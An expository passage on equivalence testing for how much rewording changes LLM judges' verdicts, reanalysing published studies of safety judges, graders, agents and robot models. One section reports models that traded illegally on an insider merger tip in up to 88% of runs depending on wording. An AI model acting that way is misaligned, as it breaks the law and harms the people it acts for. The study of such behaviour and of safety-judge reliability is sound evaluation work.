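Weng and colleagues report the excess flip rate of four judges on the records with an uncontested verdict. For GPT-5.4-mini the excess is 2.7%, with an interval from 0.2% to 5.3%. The interval extends 2.6 points above the estimate, so the one-sided bound is 2.7 + 0.84 × 2.6, or about 4.9%. In the following table, the first two columns of figures are published, and the bounds are calculated from them.

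| Judge | Excess | Published 95% interval | One-sided 95% bounds, lower / upper | With a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 0.2% to 5.3% | 0.6% / 4.9% | Detectably different yet within |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 1.3% to 5.6% | 1.6% / 5.2% | Undecided |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 0.7% to 6.9% | 1.2% / 6.4% | Undecided |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21.5% | 17.4% to 25.6% | 18.1% / 24.9% | Beyond |

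All four results are statistically significant, so the original analysis treats them alike. Comparing them with a margin gives three different readings. The Gemini-3-Flash figure counts every unreadable verdict as a flip. Without those verdicts, its excess is 6.5%, close enough to the margin that the result would probably be undecided too.

GPT-5.4-mini passes narrowly, with a bound of 4.9%. At the stricter 97.5% level, its bound is 5.3%, the top of the published interval, and it fails. Rounding in the published figures could move the 4.9% bound by about a tenth of a point. If the researchers compared single runs with a majority verdict, the true excess could be higher by far more than that. The interval supports a pass, but the result is not reliable enough to certify the judge.

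*JudgeSense* pools its judges to estimate the average effect of rewording on each task. For the task of choosing the more relevant passage, the average excess is 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 after grouping the judges by the eight companies that trained them. With only eight groups, the standard error is itself uncertain, so the factor of 1.645 is too small. The t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom accounts for this and gives 1.895. The one-sided bounds are therefore 3.4 ± 1.895 × 1.0, or about 1.5 and 5.3 points.

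The paper's 2-point margin lies between these bounds, so the result is undecided. Rewording has an effect on this task, since the lower bound is above zero, but the data can't show whether the average effect is larger or smaller than 2 points. Treating the judges as independent would shrink the standard error to about 0.64 and raise the lower bound to 2.4, which would put the effect beyond the margin.

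Even a decisive result would describe only the average judge. Estimates for the judges in this average range from −0.8 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 11.4 for Mistral-small, so a company that uses Mistral-small would learn little from a bound on the average.

Both papers test for an effect, which is the reverse of an equivalence test. Weng and colleagues define a judge as invariant if its excess is no larger than a small tolerance for every equivalent rewrite. Calling a judge invariant is therefore a claim of equivalence, but rejecting their null hypothesis can only show that a judge is sensitive.

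*JudgeSense* tests whether the average loss from rewording differs from zero and then whether it is larger than 2 points. Coherence and factuality pass the second test, meaning that their average loss is more than 2 points. Relevance and preference do not pass, but this doesn't show that their loss is below 2 points, even though the paper calls the test "equivalence-style". Equivalence on relevance would require the upper bound of its interval to be below 2, but it is 5.3.

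These tests suit the two papers' aim of showing that judges react to wording. Someone who wants to deploy a judge has the opposite burden of proof, so they have to reverse the calculation.

### Combining a test with an argument

A measured bound is more convincing when there is an independent reason to expect a small effect. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* gives both a bound and such a reason. In its main example, providers report probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. A tester measuring a model's confidence in answers A, B, C and D may find one missing from the list, and then has to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

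When an answer is missing, rescaling raises each remaining probability by at most the missing share. Suppose the model gives the four answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the last is missing. Rescaling raises the first from 0.90 to 0.90/0.99, or about 0.909, an increase of less than 0.01. In general, if the missing share is m, a remaining probability p rises to p/(1 − m), an increase of pm/(1 − m). This increase is at most m because p is at most 1 − m.

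The paper then uses TOST to check the effect on calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The margin was 0.02, and the largest difference across four set-ups was 0.00006. The algebra explains why the difference is so small, and it also applies to untested questions as long as the missing share is small. The test would catch a mistake in the software or in the algebra's assumptions.

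The same procedure doesn't always show equivalence. Changing how the software combined probabilities into a confidence score moved the calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29, many times the 0.02 margin. In the three inconclusive comparisons on 198 science questions, changing the temperature had a detectable effect, but the interval was too wide to show whether the effect was within the margin.

For rewording, an argument of this kind works only for the most trivial edits. If the software removes double spaces before the text reaches the model, the original and the edited policy become the same input, so the excess must be zero. The tester can confirm this by comparing the processed texts, then run a small test to check that the deployed system does remove the spaces. There is no comparable algebraic limit on how a language model will respond to a synonym or a rearranged sentence, so for those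 edits the tester has to rely on the measured bound.

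## Sample size, dependent data and checks that the test can detect a change

An upper bound above the margin may only mean that the study was too small. Before starting, the tester can calculate how many items the study needs for a good chance of passing a model that is truly within the margin. This chance is called the test's power, and testers usually aim for 80%.

### How many items the test needs

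For a one-sided test with a 5% error rate and 80% power, the number of items is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × s² / (M − d)²

M is the margin, d is the true effect the tester expects, and s is the standard deviation of the item scores. The 1.645 sets the error rate, as in the bound. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, because 80% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.842 standard deviations above the mean.

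For the net change, an item scores +1 or −1 if its decision flips and 0 if it doesn't. When opposite flips balance, s² is the share of decisions that change. With 5% of decisions changing, a true net change of zero and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.05 / 0.02², or about 770 pairs. That is enough to rule out drift in one direction, such as towards "safe".

TOST has to rule out drift in both directions. With 770 pairs, each of its two tests fails 20% of the time, and they never fail together, so the chance of passing both is only 60%. To raise that chance to 80%, each test may fail only 10% of the time. This replaces 0.842 with 1.282 in the sample-size formula and raises the required sample to about 1,070 pairs.

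| True net change | Pairs for a one-sided test | Pairs for TOST |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 770 | 1,070 |
| 0.5 points | 1,370 | 1,400 |
| 1 point | 3,090 | 3,090 |
| 1.5 points | 12,300 | 12,300 |

The required number of items grows quickly as the true effect approaches the margin, because the formula divides by the square of the distance between them. If the two are equal, no sample is large enough. A tester who plans for no effect will have far too few items if rewording has a small but tolerable effect.

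The same formula works for the excess flip rate. For a judge with two labels and two runs per wording, s² is roughly the share of items that reverse cleanly plus a quarter of the share that split under both wordings. In the earlier 500-item example, these shares were 3.6% and 4.8%, and the estimated excess was 1.2 points. If those figures are accurate, the test needs about 200 items for a 5-point margin and about 4,600 for a 2-point margin.

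For a model that never varies on identical text, the tester needs the exact calculation instead. With a 2-point margin, 149 items are enough if rewording never flips the model's decision, but the tester needs more than 900 if it flips the decision on 1% of items.

A published interval can also serve as a pilot study. Weng and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 uncontested records each, and both results were undecided at a 5-point margin. If the true excesses equal the estimates of 3.3% and 3.7%, Haiku would need roughly 260 records and DeepSeek roughly 900. DeepSeek needs more because its excess is closer to the margin and its scores vary more.

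### Why the share of changed answers matters

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied the same kind of calculation to models compressed to save memory. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and its compressed version, each on one test or part of a test. The statistical problem is the same as with rewording, because both versions answer the same questions and some answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

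The median share of answers that changed in this way was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but individual answers still changed in 128 of them.

Singh calculates that, with a 2-point margin, a typical comparison needs 2,164 questions from MMLU but only 749 from GPQA, a harder science test. The difference comes from the share of answers that compression changed, not from the difficulty of the questions. The required number of questions is proportional to that share, which was typically 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA.

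A tester who treated the two versions' answers as unrelated samples would overestimate how many questions the test needs. The tester would calculate the variance as 2p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. For MMLU, with a typical accuracy of 49%, this gives about 0.50 instead of the paired value of 0.14, so the tester would use 3.6 times as many questions as needed. Across the 11 tests, this factor ranged from 2.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 14.7 on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles.

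The correction is sound, but the published sample sizes are too small for TOST. Singh uses a z-value of 0.842 where TOST requires 1.282, so a study of the published size would have about 60% power instead of 80%. The sample sizes should be 39% larger, or about 3,000 questions for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA. The ratios of 2.3 to 14.7 do not change.

The error also affects Singh's claim that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more questions than ruling one out. In the example with 5% of decisions changing, a conventional two-sided test needs about 980 pairs to detect a 2-point change, which is more than 770 but fewer than the 1,070 that TOST actually needs.

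Many existing studies are too small to establish either equivalence or a difference. About 71% of the comparisons that Singh collected showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference. *JudgeSense* used 130 to 250 items per task and treated 87 combinations of judge and task as interpretable. In 36 of these, the estimated effect was smaller than the study could reliably detect.

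### Which observations are independent

The formula assumes that items are independent. Observations that share a source form a cluster, and each one adds less information than an independent observation would. If every cluster contains m observations whose scores have a correlation of r, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many observations as the formula gives.

Suppose a tester rewords each item five times and the scores for the same item have a correlation of 0.3. The study then needs 2.2 times as many pairs, which is about 1,700 pairs from 340 items instead of 770 independent pairs. Rewording 770 items once each would give the same statistical power with fewer than half the pairs. If items are easy to collect, the tester should add items before adding rewordings.

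The analysis also has to account for the clustering of rewordings within items. The tester can average the scores for each item before computing the standard error, or use a bootstrap that resamples whole items with all their rewordings, as Weng and colleagues did.

Items can also share a source. In *JudgeSense*, the 250 relevance items came from 50 search topics and the 250 coherence items from 92 articles. When *JudgeSense* resampled topics and articles instead of items, no interval for a task's average effect widened by more than 0.2 points, so the dependence was harmless there. An earlier version of the analysis inferred sources from the items' names and treated all the factuality and preference items as unrelated, although many shared a question. Testers should record each item's source when they collect it.

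Models from one company often share training data and methods, so they are not independent evidence about models in general. The 25 judges in *JudgeSense* came from eight companies, one of which supplied seven. Grouping the judges by company made the standard errors 1.37 to 1.63 times larger. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, this is equivalent to losing 47% to 62% of the judges.

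With the judges treated as independent, the average loss from rewording was significantly above 2 points on all four tasks. After the grouping, it was significantly above 2 points only for coherence and factuality. Preference had a p-value of 0.042 after grouping, which was no longer significant once corrected for testing four tasks. Relevance was not significant even without that correction.

Larger standard errors also raise the upper bound in an equivalence test. The adjustment matters for a claim about judges in general, but a company that wants to certify one judge can ignore it because its claim doesn't cover the others.

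Repeated runs over the same questions also don't increase the number of distinct questions in the sample. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether encouraging a model to reason for longer helps it solve puzzles about rearranging a list. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.2 points across 12 models, and the paper reports that TOST was consistent with equivalence within 5 points. Each condition had three runs, which gives three average scores.

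Guo and colleagues acknowledge that three values are too few for a bootstrap interval, so they report standard deviations instead. One resample in 27 consists of the lowest value three times, so the bottom of a 95% interval is always the lowest value. For GPT-4o, accuracy was 28.3% (standard deviation 1.8 points) without the encouragement and 29.1% (1.7 points) with it. If the runs are independent and normally distributed, the one-sided upper bound on the gain is about 3.8 points, which is within the margin.

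Three runs are very few for checking those assumptions, and they show only how much the score varies on the same puzzles. Each condition had 5,000 puzzles, and the paper used the individual results for other tests. Comparing the two prompts puzzle by puzzle would have given much stronger evidence about the prompts' effect on new puzzles.

### Fixed wordings and freshly sampled ones

If a tester writes five versions of a policy and applies them to 1,000 records, resampling the records gives a valid bound for those five versions. That is enough for a company that will use exactly those wordings, but the bound does not include the uncertainty about how five other versions would have performed.

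A claim about a generator's average requires a fresh sample of rewordings. The simplest design gives each item its own rewording. Differences between wordings then add to the spread of the item scores, so the usual standard error includes them. Weng and colleagues describe generating rewrites for each record, but every rewrite started from the same base policy, so their intervals cover only rewordings of that policy. Under a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess among the four main judges to the largest.

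A low average flip rate can hide a bad wording that changes many decisions. Suppose one rewording in 20 flips 30% of decisions and the others flip none. The average flip rate is 1.5%, and a large enough study would show that this is within a 2-point margin. But a company that picks one rewording at random and uses it for every case has a 5% chance of picking a bad one. A test of five randomly chosen rewordings would include no bad ones 77% of the time.

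To measure how much wordings differ in their effect on decisions, the tester has to apply several of them to the same items. *JudgeSense* cannot rank its templates because each item appeared under only one pair of templates, so a difference between two pairs could come from the templates or from the items.

### Testing several classes of edit

A tester may run separate tests of whether a model tolerates typing errors, synonyms, passive sentences and other classes of edit. Whether these tests need a correction for multiple comparisons depends on what the tester wants to claim.

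If the claim is that every class passes, each test can use the full 5% error rate. Suppose the true excess for synonyms is above the margin. A false claim then requires synonyms to pass by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can only make the claim harder to establish. Neither of the two tests in TOST needs a correction, for the same reason. *GENIE* therefore did not need its stricter threshold of 0.008 to claim that all six story features passed.

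Requiring every class to pass takes more data. If six classes each have an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all six pass only 26% of the time. In the example that needed 770 pairs, an 80% chance of passing all six would take about 1,480 pairs per class.

A tester who runs six tests and then claims equivalence for whichever classes pass needs to correct for multiple testing. If all six classes had an excess exactly at the margin, at least one would pass by chance in about 26% of studies. Holm's method keeps this risk to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/6, the second with 5%/5 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

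Pooling the classes into one test avoids the correction but supports only a claim about their average. Weng and colleagues measured a pooled excess of 3.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but the excess was 9.1% for moved exceptions and about 1% for each of the other two classes.

### Positive controls

A judge that ignored the policy and always answered "unsafe" would have no excess flips. Neither would a good judge if a programming error always sent it the original policy instead of a reworded one. Both would pass an equivalence test, so the tester needs evidence that the test could have detected a change.

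Drug trials have the same problem. If patients do equally well on a new drug and an established one, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, because the patients skipped their doses or would have recovered anyway. Regulators use the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Investigators can demonstrate it by adding a placebo group and showing that the established drug does better than the placebo.

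For a language model, the equivalent check is to make an edit that should change its decisions. Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six kinds of misconduct. In the strict policy, they used phrases such as "must not" and told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. In the lenient policy, they used "should avoid" and told the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Each judge applied both policies to 200 records.

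| Judge | Verdicts changed | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Changed on uncontested records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 | 58.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 | 30.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 | 31.3% |

Run-to-run noise would flip decisions in both directions, so these judges were responding to the policy. A judge that ignored the policy would fail this test even though it would pass the rewording test.

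The last column shows that the judges changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of uncontested records, meaning those whose human labels were the same under a strict and a lenient labelling rule. The comparison is only approximate because the human labellers used different instructions from the judges, but many of the changes look like overreactions. The control therefore shows that the judges respond to the policy, but it doesn't show that they apply it well.

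Weng and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic policy changes "with comparable strength". When the policy became lenient, each of the four judges changed at least three times as many verdicts as its largest excess under any equivalent edit.

A control this strong is also little evidence that the test could detect an effect of 5 points, because a few dozen records would be enough to notice that a third of the verdicts had changed. A milder edit in the same study, which softened "must not" to "should avoid", produced an excess of only 1.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and −2.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The judges may have missed the difference, or the softer wording may have left the correct verdict unchanged on most records. A more informative control would change a rule that decides a known, small share of the records, perhaps 5% to 10%, so the tester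 knows roughly how many verdicts should change.

The tester can check the statistical calculation separately with simulated data. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of whether a language model can replace one of several human annotators without reducing their agreement by more than a margin. The simulated models made more or fewer errors than the simulated humans, so the researchers knew which models should pass. A tester of rewording can take stored decisions, alter enough of them to create an excess exactly at the margin, and repeat the analysis many times. The analysis should find equivalence in no more than about 5% of the repetitions.

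Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often sufficient. This figure does not apply to flip rates, because their default margin allows disagreement among the annotators to rise by a tenth of its existing level. With a 2-point margin on flips, 100 items are too few even for a model that never flips.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Counting rewrites with unreadable verdicts as flips raised Gemini-3-Flash's excess from 7.6% to 26.6%. Weng and colleagues call the higher figure a worst case, but it leaves out 55 of the 300 records because their original runs had unreadable verdicts. Counting the 165 equivalent rewrites of those records as flips too would raise the excess to about 40%.

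Dropping missing answers is risky in an equivalence test because the answers may be missing in the same cases that rewording affects. In *JudgeSense*, all of Claude Sonnet's refusals were on a task that used medical texts, and most other judges refused none of the same prompts. A rewording can also cause a refusal, in which case dropping the pair discards a real effect. *JudgeSense* leaves refused pairs out of its main score but separately reports how often only one of the two wordings led to a refusal.

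Counting "no verdict" as an extra label keeps every item in the analysis. *JudgeSense* rejects this for refusals because a judge that refused everything would then agree with itself perfectly. But such a judge would fail the positive control, and the tester can also set a limit on the share of missing answers.

However the tester has chosen in advance to handle pairs without a verdict, the bound is worth recomputing with all of those pairs counted as flips. If the new bound is also below the margin, the missing verdicts cannot have produced the pass. With a 2-point margin, a model will almost certainly fail this check if more than 2% of its pairs lack a verdict.

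The tester also has to use the same rule for extracting answers from replies in every run, original or reworded, and should settle that rule on pilot data. When Singh rescored one model's stored GSM8K answers with a different extraction rule, the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

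## What has been measured

Researchers have measured how rewording affects safety verdicts, grades, choices in a moral scenario, and the work of agents and robots. They were mostly looking for an effect, and none of the studies below tested whether the effect was smaller than a margin. Some published enough detail for a reader to work out what the result of such a test would have been.

### Safety verdicts

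Weng and colleagues tested five judges on records of agents' conduct from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge. The base policy required the judge to answer "unsafe" if the agent did any of six things, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorization. Each judge read every record at temperature zero, three times under the base policy and once under each of five rewrites. The table gives the excess flip rate for the three rewrites that were meant to keep the policy's meaning.

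| Judge | Records | Repeat disagreement | Syntax | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 245 | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

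The Gemini-3-Flash row leaves out unreadable verdicts. Three judges were most sensitive to the position of exceptions, but Gemini-3-Flash was more sensitive to syntax, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess for any of the three edits. Weng and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the position of exceptions the judges' "universal weakness".

Individual cases don't point to a simple mechanism. When a synonym edit replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", DeepSeek-V3.2 switched its verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" on the agent that had republished a health article. Weng and colleagues suggest that the new phrase prompted a stricter reading. But the same replacement changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" on an agent that had collected a competitor's prices without checking the website's terms.

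The published intervals for each edit give these one-sided 95% upper bounds:

| Judge | Syntax | Synonyms | Moved exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.7% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.9% | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 14.0% | 8.5% | 10.0% |

Five of the twelve bounds are below the study's 5-point margin. If Weng and colleagues compared each rewrite with a majority verdict, the true excess could be higher by up to half the judge's repeat disagreement. After that correction, only the synonym bounds for GPT-5.4-mini (4.7) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (3.6) would certainly stay below 5 points. Only Gemini-3-Flash's response to syntax is clearly beyond the margin. Even the 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 may still be within the margin, because its lower bound is about 4.1%.

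GPT-5.6-sol is the judge most likely to pass on all three edits together, but its results have no interval. If its verdicts vary about as much as GPT-5.4-mini's, its pooled bound would be about 1.2%, or 4.3% after the largest possible correction for a majority comparison. Either would be within 5 points, but certifying the judge would require computing the bound from its actual verdicts.

### Two tests that disagree about GPT-5.4-mini

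GPT-5.4-mini's pooled excess of 1.1% was not significant. Weng and colleagues also ran a Fisher exact test, which checks whether two proportions differ, and it gave a p-value below 0.0001 for this judge. They reported that the odds of a changed verdict were 2.38 times as high with a rewrite as without one.

The two tests give different results, apparently because they use different noise levels. GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed under about 7.9% of the equivalent rewrites. Compared with its repeat disagreement of 6.8%, that gives an odds ratio of only about 1.2. An odds ratio near 2.38 requires a noise level of about 3.4%, which is the share of original runs that differed from the majority of their three. This share is always half the repeat disagreement, because when one run of three differs, two of the three pairs disagree but only one of the three runs departs from the majority. The odds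 ratios for the other three main judges also roughly fit a halved noise level.

Half the repeat disagreement is too low a baseline, because each original run counts toward the majority it is compared with and a run on a rewrite does not. For the earlier example judge, which has a 90% chance of answering "unsafe" under either wording, a new run differs from the majority 12.2% of the time, but an original run does so only 9% of the time. The Fisher test would count that gap as an effect of the rewording, and it also treats runs on the same record as independent. Its tiny p-value is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5.4-mini is sensitive to wording, although the true excess may still be above 1.1%.

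### Flips on clear-cut records

Weng and colleagues emphasize flips under equivalent edits to records where the strict and lenient human labels agree. These made up 18% of all flips for GPT-5.4-mini, 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 43% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The share was also 31% for GPT-5.6-sol, and they conclude that greater capability does not remove the problem.

These shares include run-to-run noise and depend on the mix of records and edits. In the samples used for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two-thirds of the records with both labels were clear-cut, and three of the five main rewrites were equivalent. If noise alone caused flips and affected all records and edits equally, 40% of the flips would fall on clear-cut records under equivalent edits. GPT-5.6-sol was tested on the same kind of sample, so its observed share of 31% is no evidence that rewording affected it. For GPT-5.4-mini,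 whose sample was half clear-cut, the share expected from noise alone is 30%, and the judge's observed share was 18%.

A better measure is the excess flip rate on clear-cut records, which was between 2.7% and 3.7% for the three judges without unreadable verdicts. It was similar on contested records, at 3.3% to 4.0%. A company therefore can't assume that rewording matters only in borderline cases.

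### Whether the safety results repeat

Weng and colleagues repeated parts of the study under other conditions. They collected new verdicts under the original policy, tested longer records from a third collection, ATBench, and wrote a second base policy organized around ASSEBench's risk categories.

| Judge | Main study | Later collection | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 1.9% | −0.9% | 6.1% |
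| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.6% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Only DeepSeek-V3.2 was consistent. Gemini-3-Flash looked by far the most sensitive judge in the main study, but when the researchers collected new verdicts, its excess fell by more than half and its repeat disagreement rose from 1.1% to 4.8%. They note that providers may have updated their models in between. Sampling error and unreadable verdicts may also have contributed. A bound from the main study would have been much too high for Gemini-3-Flash a few months later, which is the safer direction for an error. For GPT-5.4-mini, the bound would have been too low when the policy changed.

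The judges also flipped on mostly different records. For any two judges, both flipped on fewer than a fifth of the records on which at least one did. Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that each model has its own weaknesses. Independent noise would also produce little overlap, so this is weaker evidence for their reading than it seems, but it still gives no reason to apply one judge's bound to another.

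### Grades and preferences

*JudgeSense* tested 25 judges on 880 items with existing human labels. The judges decided whether a statement was factually correct, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages for a search topic, or chose the better of two responses. In the last two tasks, each judge saw the candidates in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first would be right only half the time.

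| Task | Items | Judges included | Average excess | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | 19 | 18.1 points | 2.6 |
| Factuality | 250 | 24 | 5.7 points | 1.2 |
| Preference | 130 | 20 | 4.5 points | 1.2 |
| Relevance | 250 | 24 | 3.4 points | 1.0 |

The averages exclude judges whose repeat agreement on the task is below 0.90, and the standard errors account for similarities between judges from the same company.

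Of the 16 judges with interpretable results on all four tasks, 14 lost the most on coherence. The judges were also bad at this task. The most accurate one matched the experts' rounded rating on 45.2% of summaries, while a judge that always answered "4" would have matched 34.8%. Most ratings that differed between wordings differed by only one point, so the instability is milder than a rate of 18 extra changes per 100 ratings suggests.

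A five-point scale also gives a judge more ways to disagree with itself than two labels do. To see how much this mattered, the researchers grouped ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and 1 to 3 as "low" in both the repeat and reworded runs, so a move from 4 to 5 no longer counted as a change but a move from 3 to 4 still did. The average excess fell 59%, from 18.1 points to 7.4, leaving coherence only about 1.3 times as sensitive as factuality. A different dividing line would have changed the size of this drop.

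The relevant figure depends on how the rating is used. For someone who publishes scores from 1 to 5, it is 18.1. For a system that uses the rating only to accept summaries scoring 4 or higher, it is 7.4, which is still larger than a 5-point margin.

### Why larger models were not less sensitive

*JudgeSense* tested the Qwen3 model at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that size did not predict the excess. The underlying rates, shown here in order of size, are more interesting.

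| Task | Flip rate | Repeat disagreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 14.8 / 11.2 / 4.8% | 8.8 / 7.0 / 0.4% | 6.0 / 4.2 / 4.4 points |
| Coherence | 44.0 / 42.4 / 29.6% | 27.2 / 22.0 / 2.4% | 16.8 / 20.4 / 27.2 points |
| Relevance | 13.0 / 6.8 / 4.8% | 9.2 / 4.0 / 0.8% | 3.2 / 0.4 / 3.6 points |
| Preference | 23.1 / 13.1 / 4.6% | 17.3 / 8.8 / 0.4% | 6.5 / 5.0 / 2.7 points |

The excess for relevance and preference again uses only one order of the candidates. The researchers do not interpret three of the results in the table, coherence for the two smaller models and preference for the smallest, because their repeat agreement is low.

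On every task, larger models changed fewer decisions after a rewording. They also changed fewer when the wording stayed the same, and the two rates fell by similar amounts, so the difference between them showed no consistent trend with size. In this family, larger models were more repeatable judges, but not reliably less sensitive to wording. Noise may also have hidden some of the smaller models' sensitivity, which would partly explain why the difference appeared to rise with size on coherence. One family is little evidence for a general rule, and GPT-5.6-sol was hardly more repeatable than GPT-5.4-mini as a safety judge.

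Newer models were not consistently better or worse than older ones. An older Gemini Flash model had an excess of 29.8 points on coherence, compared with 6.2 for Gemini-3.7-flash. But Llama-4-Scout, another fairly recent model, had the largest average excess of the 16 judges with four interpretable results. *JudgeSense* draws no conclusion from this, since the models also differ in size and training.

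### Which grading results would pass

*JudgeSense* reports 87 interpretable combinations of judge and task. For three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen-3.6-flash and GLM-5.2, the whole 95% interval on relevance lies below the study's 2-point margin. Selecting these three after seeing all 87 results requires a correction for multiple comparisons, and with Holm's method only DeepSeek-V4-Pro would remain.

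With a 5-point margin, roughly a quarter of the combinations would pass before any such correction, using one-sided bounds calculated from the published intervals. More than half of those are on relevance and none are on coherence. Some are based on only two or three flips, where the bootstrap gives bounds that are too low. On this evidence, a company that only needs a judge to compare passages has several plausible candidates, but one that needs coherence rated on a five-point scale has none.

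### Choices in an insider-trading scenario

Researchers have tested whether wording affects a model's own choices when it has an incentive to break the law. In one experiment, a model manages a company's share portfolio and receives a tip about an unannounced merger. It can trade on the tip, which is illegal, or refrain. The researchers compared the original scenario with 36 rewordings in nine groups, which changed names, formatting, punctuation, individual sentences or the whole text. They ran each version 300 times on each of seven models, at a temperature of 0.7.

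GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade throughout. The other four models varied widely with the wording, and three of them traded illegally in 0% of runs under one wording and between 70% and 88% under another. Llama-3.3-70B traded illegally in 88.3% of runs when its employer was called Phoenix Asset Management and in 43.0% when it was called Meridian Partners. By the formula for two labels, that 45-point difference corresponds to an excess flip rate of about 20 points.

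Chance can't explain gaps of this size. When the researchers ran the original scenario in six batches of 300, the results varied much less between batches. With a true rate of 77%, the highest and lowest of six such batches would typically differ by about 6 points through chance alone. This design separates the effect of wording from noise well because 300 runs measure the probability of each choice directly.

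All the results come from one scenario, so they can't support a bound for moral choices in general. The gap between the highest and lowest of the 37 rates measures the extremes, so the average effect of a rewording must be smaller. Not all the edits were strictly harmless, either. The company's name has no bearing on whether the trade is legal, but one full rewrite changed a surprise merger into an acquisition to be announced the next day, and a trader could reasonably expect the two events to move the share price differently.

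For the three models that always refused, no illegal trades in 300 runs gives an upper bound of 1.0% on the rate of illegal trades for any one wording, or about 2.2% for all 37 at once. That would support equivalence within 3 percentage points for these exact texts. But a model that always refuses in this scenario may still be sensitive to wording when the decision is closer. To rule that out, the researchers would need to test the same models in a scenario where they sometimes choose each option.

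### Agents solving problems

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave seven models 19 multi-step problems in science, mathematics and economics. Each problem appeared in eight versions. One was unaltered, to show how much answers vary by chance. Others reordered the facts, shortened the text or presented the problem as an exam question or a business task. The last added a contrast with a different situation, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not strictly preserve the meaning.

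A small language model scored how similar each answer was in meaning to a reference solution. The researchers called an answer stable if its score changed by less than 0.05 after rewording. Qwen3-30B was stable most often, at 79.6%, compared with 69.7% for the much larger Qwen3-235B, and the researchers concluded that larger models are more fragile. In their results for the Hermes family, however, the larger model was more stable by this measure, with Hermes-4-405B at 67.1% and Hermes-4-70B at 50.7%.

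These percentages are based on similarity scores, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give a flip rate. Two solutions that differ only in the final number can have nearly the same score, while a correct answer with a different explanation may score quite differently. The stability rate also doesn't subtract the variation between runs of the unaltered problem. It seems to include those runs, because the published percentages match counts out of 152, which is 19 problems in all eight versions. With only 19 problems, the study could not have established a narrow bound even if it had scored the final answers as right or wrong.

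### Robots that follow instructions

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Each simulated episode ended in success or failure. The models' developers had trained them for the test tasks with one fixed instruction per task, and the standard evaluation uses the same instructions word for word.

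Paraphrasing reduced the success rate of one model, OpenVLA, from 85.6% to 47.6% over 250 episodes with matched starting positions. The interval for this 38-point drop is 31.2 to 44.8 points. Restructuring the sentence lowered success by 48.0 points, compared with 28.8 for typing errors and odd capitalization and 14.8 for replacing words.

A language model had approved all 240 paraphrases that the researchers used, but one of the researchers later judged that 32% of them changed the task. With those excluded, every estimated loss from a single paraphrase stayed inside its original interval, so faulty edits do not account for the result. The high rejection rate is still a reason not to rely on a model to certify edits.

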